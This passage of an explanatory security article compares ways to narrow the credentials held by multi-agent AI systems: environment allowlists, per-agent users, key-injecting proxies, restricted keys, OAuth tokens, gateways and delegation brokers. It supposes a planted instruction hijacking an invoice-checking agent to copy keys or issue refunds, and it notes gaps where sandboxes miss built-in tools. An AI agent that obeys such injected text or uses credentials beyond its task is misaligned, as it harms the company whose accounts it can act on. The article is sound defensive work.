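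These numbers are invented, and the explanation is an inference from developers' incentives. There is little direct evidence of their motives. The community server's developers said they preferred convenience, but they speak for one project. Auth0 says that teams default to API keys because they are simple, and that requesting broad scopes is easier than working out the right ones, but it sells an alternative and gives no data. Anthropic promotes short-lived tokens but still recommends API keys to developers who want to get started quickly. All this fits the idea that effort matters, but it doesn't show how many developers reject narrower keys and how many have never heard of them.

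People who would bear the loss can change the incentives if they control the service's settings. According to OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety*, administrators can set a maximum lifetime for new keys. Mistral AI offers a similar policy, but leaves it off by default and doesn't apply it to existing keys. On GitHub, an organisation's owners can block classic tokens, which removes the easy alternative to fine-grained tokens.

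Quarkus, an open-source Java project, restricted access with classic personal tokens in 2026. In *Restricting access with personal token classic on quarkusio org*, Smet (2026) gave developers until the end of April to switch to fine-grained tokens and asked them to select only the permissions they needed. He also took on some of the extra work by offering to help anyone who had trouble setting one up.

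## What narrows a credential today, and what each measure leaves

Quarkus could restrict classic tokens because its maintainers control their organisation's settings. The engineer in the example can also limit her agents' access without waiting for a protocol or a service to change. When every agent has every tool, her four agents and three broad credentials make 12 agent-credential pairs, but the team's tasks require only three. She can remove the other nine and reduce what the credential in each remaining pair permits.

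### Permitted variables and separate users

The easiest measure is to run each agent as its own process and pass it only the environment variables on an allowlist. This keeps out every unlisted secret, whatever its name, whereas Gemini CLI's filter checks for suspicious names.

Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates coding agents, builds each agent's environment from two such lists. According to Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation*, the first contains general variables such as PATH and HOME, and the second depends on the agent. Claude Code gets an Anthropic key, for example, and Codex gets an OpenAI key. No setting turns the filter off. Codex has its own optional filter for the commands it runs. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes how users can start from an empty environment and add variables by name.

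The engineer can test a filter like this in a few minutes by setting a fake `DATABASE_URL`, asking an agent to write its environment to a file, and checking that the fake value isn't in the file.

Bernstein's general list looks harmless, but it includes `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, the location of a helper program that logs in to other machines with the user's SSH keys. If the engineer's keys can write to her repositories, the code reader probably can too, even though it has no token and can't read the keys. The filter also adds some work, because a tool that needs a token no longer gets it automatically. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends handing over such tokens only after explicit approval.

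The list doesn't stop one agent from reading another's environment, which was possible in all three products that Li and colleagues tested. Linux shows a process's starting environment in a file, and the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026) describes an access check on opening it. According to the Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)*, the two processes must have the same user and group IDs, unless the reader has a special privilege. Giving each agent its own system user therefore prevents agents from reading each other's environments this way. Yama, an optional Linux security module, doesn't prevent it, because Yama restricts attaching to another process but not this kind of reading.

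A container can also hide files and other processes. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates containers as medium in complexity, compared with low for a lightweight sandbox and medium to high for a virtual machine. Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose keys in files such as `.env`. The engineer should also check that the sandbox covers all of an agent's tools. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* points out that a sandbox covering only the processes the host application starts does not restrict the file and search tools built into the host itself.

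Suppose she gives each subagent its own user, its own tool server and the one credential it needs. Three pairs of agent and credential remain, and each credential is as broad as before. If the invoice checker can read its tool server's environment, it can still copy the full Stripe key and use it to issue refunds. If the agents still share one set of tool servers, there may still be 12 pairs, because an agent can call a tool without having the key in its own environment.

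Some program also has to hold all three credentials to hand them out. That program should be a simple start-up script. If the coordinator handed them out, the one agent that needs no credentials would have all of them.

### A proxy that adds the key

The company can go further and take the key out of the agent's environment altogether. It runs a proxy outside the invoice checker's container, and the proxy adds the key to outgoing requests:

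1. A tool in the container prepares a request to Stripe, with a placeholder where the key belongs.
2. The proxy intercepts the request and checks that it is going to Stripe.
3. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
4. Stripe answers, and the proxy passes the answer back to the tool.

Docker uses this method in its local sandboxes for agents. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a stricter version that ties each secret to exact host names and to one header, a labelled line in the request. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks and records the request. The software also won't start if a file in the agent's workspace contains the real secret.

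A proxy can't add a key to an encrypted request without decrypting it first, so the engineer has to install the proxy's certificate in the container. Some programs also bypass the proxy. For example, Anthropic notes that `fetch` in Node.js ignores the usual proxy settings by default. A tool server outside the container can make the request itself instead, which avoids the decryption but requires a tool for each service.

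Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a product that adds keys this way. They ran code in its sandbox, first with a connection to an economic data service and then with one to GitHub, and decided in advance what should happen in each of 16 probes. All 16 came out as expected:

- A request to GitHub succeeded, although the code that sent it had no credential.
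- The researchers found no credential in the environment variables or in the usual places on disk.
- Three websites that repeat whatever headers they receive showed no sign of the key.
- A request to OpenAI failed for lack of a credential, so the product hadn't sent the GitHub key there.

The connection to the data service failed because the product put the key in a header, but the service expects it in the web address.

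This is decent evidence that the product keeps keys away from agents under ordinary conditions. However, the researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the product, and they didn't test redirects. In a redirect, a service's reply sends the request to another address, and a poorly designed proxy might send the key there too.

They also scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum score of 25. They estimated that the product reduces the threat of an agent finding a credential in its environment from 20 to 4, but reduces the threat of a connection having too many permissions only from 20 to 15. The scores are opinions, but a company has little reason to understate what its own product does.

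The two scores differ because hiding a credential isn't the same as narrowing it. Hiding keeps the agent from copying the secret. Narrowing reduces what anyone can do with it. Suppose a planted instruction takes over the invoice checker, which can send any request to Stripe:

| What the attacker tries | Full key in the environment | Full key behind a proxy | Read-only key in the environment | Read-only key behind a proxy |
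|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the key | Works, and gives access to the whole account | Fails | Works, and gives access to invoices | Fails |
| Issue a refund | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Read every customer's invoices | Works | Works | Works | Works |

With the full key behind a proxy, the refund still works. The request is going to Stripe, so the proxy adds the key, and Stripe receives a valid request. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a similar design for healthcare, notes that an attacker who takes over an agent gets access to the proxy's interface but not the raw keys. Until the company stops the agent, the attacker can make any request the proxy forwards.

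A proxy can narrow access if it also checks what each request does. In *Aegis OS* (2026), the rules for a secret can list the permitted domain, methods and path prefixes. The engineer could have the proxy add the Stripe key only to read requests to paths starting with `/v1/invoices`, so a refund request would go out without the key. These rules work less well for Slack, where the channel name is in the request body. To limit the poster to one channel, the proxy would have to parse the body.

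The proxy must also tell the agents apart. If it adds each key only for the subagent that needs it, three pairs remain, and each agent can use its key for everything the proxy's rules allow. If it treats all requests from the machine alike, there are 12 pairs again. *Aegis OS* gives each sandbox a random token for its connection to the proxy, so that one agent can't pose as another.

### A separate, restricted key for each agent

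The company can get the third column of the table without a proxy. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, and the services in the example allow this. The engineer would replace the three broad credentials with:

- a fine-grained GitHub token that can read the contents of one repository
- a restricted Stripe key that can read invoices
- a Slack token that can only post, for a bot that belongs to only one channel.

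Each subagent gets one of these and the coordinator gets none. The same three pairs remain, but each is now close to what the task requires. The invoice checker can still read old invoices as well as this week's, and the poster can still post any text in its channel.

An important advantage of restricted keys over proxy rules is that the outside service enforces the limits, while a proxy's rules apply only to requests that go through the proxy. Stripe would refuse a refund requested with the read-only key whether the request came from the invoice checker, a broken tool server or a thief.

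For this team, restricted keys are probably less work than a proxy, so the engineer might reasonably start there. With more agents, a proxy becomes less work. One proxy can serve fifty agents, whereas restricted keys may require a separate decision about permissions for each agent's job, and someone has to replace all the keys.

The keys are still bearer credentials and may last for months, so a thief can use a stolen one until the company notices. They also cover only the jobs the engineer planned for. If the coordinator starts a new kind of subagent, there is no key for it, and it is tempting to reuse an existing one.

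### Hosted servers and tokens for one audience

OAuth can replace the long-lived keys with short-lived tokens. If the services run their own tool servers, the engineer can connect her agents to those. She logs in to each service in a browser, and her client receives a token that only that service's tool server should accept.

This takes little work if a suitable server exists. Otherwise the company has to build the login and token storage itself, and its server still needs a credential for the outside service.

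Naming an audience in a token keeps it from working at other services, but doesn't limit what an agent can do at the service it names. If a token names Stripe's server as its audience and permits refunds, a hijacked agent can still send a refund request there.

The number of pairs depends on how the agents connect. If all four agents share one client, each can use its three tokens, which makes 12 pairs, each as broad as the permissions the engineer approved. If each subagent has its own client and login, there are three pairs.

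The tokens also have to be stored somewhere. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports on a Linux machine where Claude Code was logged in to several remote tool servers. All the access tokens were in one plain-text file, which only the user could read. Any program running as that user could read it too. Each token might work at only one server, but a thief who copied the file would have a token for every server on the list. Separate system users help here as well, because each agent then has its own file. (SecretSpec makes a tool for managing secrets.)

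An OAuth extension called DPoP ties each token to a key that the program must prove it holds. Ganesan proposes combining DPoP with keys that never leave secure hardware. In his design, a person signs a statement listing what an agent may do, and any statement the agent passes on can permit only a subset of those actions. Ganesan hasn't fully built this, and outside services would need to support it.

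### A gateway that checks every call

The measures so far mostly set limits in advance. A gateway between the agents and their tools instead decides whether to allow each call as it happens, using rules that the model can't change. Surapani and colleagues argue that this is the right time to decide, because a broad credential granted at the start can't show whether a later action fits the task. They found few documented systems in which people can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards.

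Kortam's *Secure shared AI agents with identity-aware access and spend controls* describes a finance agent that several departments share through LiteLLM, a gateway from Kortam's employer. The gateway checks who is calling, applies rules about which teams may use which agents and tool servers, and logs the calls. It also stores the credentials for the systems behind it. The finance server has one tool for revenue summaries, open to all authorised callers, and another for payroll details. For the payroll tool, the gateway attaches the user's own OAuth token, and the finance server checks whether that user may see the data.

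When the finance agent calls a model or another agent, the finance agent itself passes on the ID of the user it is working for. A hijacked agent could presumably pass on a different ID, and the logs would then show the wrong user.

The engineer in the example could use a gateway to give each subagent one tool and refuse everything else. The agents would then have three narrow pairs, even if the gateway itself used the full keys. But the full keys would still exist, all in one place.

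In April 2026 a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway let anyone who could reach it run commands on its database without logging in. Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company, explain in *Security Update* that the flaw was in the code that checks API keys. SecurityWeek reports that the first attacks came 36 hours after the flaw appeared in GitHub's public database of security advisories. The attackers targeted three tables, which held API keys, credentials for model providers and the gateway's environment variables.

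A month earlier, attackers had published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package, designed to steal secrets from machines that ran them. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* cites an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that more than 2,500 organisations may have been exposed.

These incidents don't prove that a gateway is worse than keys in scattered files, which also leak often. A company can guard and update one store more easily than fifty, but a single flaw can expose everything in it, so it is worth restricting the keys kept there.

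### Dantuluri and Sundi's broker

A gateway can check calls without controlling how agents pass authority to each other. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that does both. It relies on workload identity, which is cryptographic proof of which program is calling. In the example team, it would work like this:

1. Each agent proves its identity to the broker.
2. The engineer logs in, and the broker issues the coordinator a token for the whole weekly check.
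3. The coordinator asks the broker for a token for the invoice checker. The broker issues a new one that permits only the smaller task, expires soon and works only for the invoice checker.
4. The invoice checker sends each tool call to the broker with its token. The broker checks the token and its restrictions, allows or refuses the call, and adds the chain of delegation to a log that shows signs of tampering.
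5. If someone revokes the coordinator's token, the tokens derived from it stop working too.

In simplified form, the two tokens might contain this:

```
held by:  coordinator
permits:  read repository, read invoices, post to channel
expires:  10:00

held by:  invoice checker
permits:  read invoices
expires:  09:10
```

The broker signs each token by computing a code from the token's contents and a secret that only the broker has. An agent that deleted a restriction or changed the holder's name would need the secret to compute a matching code, so authority can only shrink from one agent to the next. The program is about 160 lines of Python.

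The researchers attacked the design in 11 ways, and the broker refused every attempt. They tried to forge a token from scratch and with a guessed secret. They tried to remove a restriction, widen one and insert a malformed one. They replayed a stolen token and tried to rebind it to another agent. They asked for a wider scope during an exchange and tried to delegate a token that the agent didn't hold. They also tried to use an expired token and the child of a revoked one.

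The broker also rejected all 200,000 random and altered tokens in a forgery test. Nobody could expect to guess a valid signing code of the usual length in billions of years, so even a mediocre program should reject them all. The test can still catch careless mistakes, such as accepting a token the program can't read. The 11 deliberate attacks are better evidence about the design, although the broker's builders also chose the attacks.

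Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a new token took about 5.4. A thousand decisions would take less than 3 milliseconds, far less than a model needs to write a thousand tool calls. A real broker would run separately from the agents, so sending it the request would probably take longer than the decision. Dantuluri and Sundi expect the main burden to be running the broker and the identity system.

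The researchers simulated 2,000 random cases of delegation in which an attacker took over a subagent. The environment had 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. The compromised subagent could reach all 8,100 in every case with one shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

The first number follows from the set-up. The shared token permits every action, so in an environment with a million actions the result would have been a million. The second number is the average size of the tasks in the simulation, since the broker limits each subagent to its task. The 5,400-fold difference is therefore not an estimate of how much safer a real company would be. The simulation does show that the broker's code makes the damage depend on the size of the task, not the size of the environment. This is the main point, and the researchers acknowledge that the size of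 the reduction is secondary.

All of this assumes that the broker can tell the agents apart. In one test, an attacker presented both a stolen token and the victim's identity, and the token worked. Dantuluri and Sundi report this as an assumption of the design. If the example team ran all four agents in one program, the agents would probably share one identity, and the engineer would first have to separate them, as in the measure that takes the least work.

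A broker also can't detect every misuse. If the coordinator's task included refunds, its token would allow a planted refund request unless the token also limited the amount or the customer.

Stripe wouldn't accept the broker's tokens either, so the broker or a tool server behind it would still need a Stripe key. An attacker who took over the broker could get its signing secret and create a token for anything. The researchers tested the broker without a live model, and they haven't yet released its code or connected it to any of the frameworks they examined.

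Other designs avoid asking a central broker at every step. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons, which each agent can narrow by itself before passing them on. It also tries to infer the necessary permissions from the user's ordinary-language request. This would be very useful if it were reliable, but the system would enforce any wrong permissions it inferred. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs the narrower token it passes on, and the system checks the entire chain each time a token is used, including whether anyone has revoked an earlier token. Separate rules set which types of agent may delegate to which others and how long the chain can get.

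### Effort and remaining gaps

The effort in this table is for a team the size of the example's:

| Measure | Cause it addresses | Effort | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted variables, with a separate user or container for each agent | Processes inherit or read each other's secrets | Low for the list, medium for containers | Three pairs at best, each with the full credential |
| Proxy that adds the key | Agents can copy the secret | Medium, mainly because of encryption | The agent can still do whatever the key permits and the proxy forwards |
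| Separate, restricted key for each agent | One broad key serves several jobs | Low to medium, and grows with the number of jobs | Keys are long-lived, work for a thief and don't adapt to new tasks |
| Hosted server with OAuth tokens for one audience | Static keys, and tokens that work at several services | Low if the service runs the server, high otherwise | Approved permissions may be broad, and agents with one client share them |
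| Gateway or broker | No check on each call, and no narrowing between agents | High | Credentials sit in one place, and the checks depend on reliable identities and good rules |
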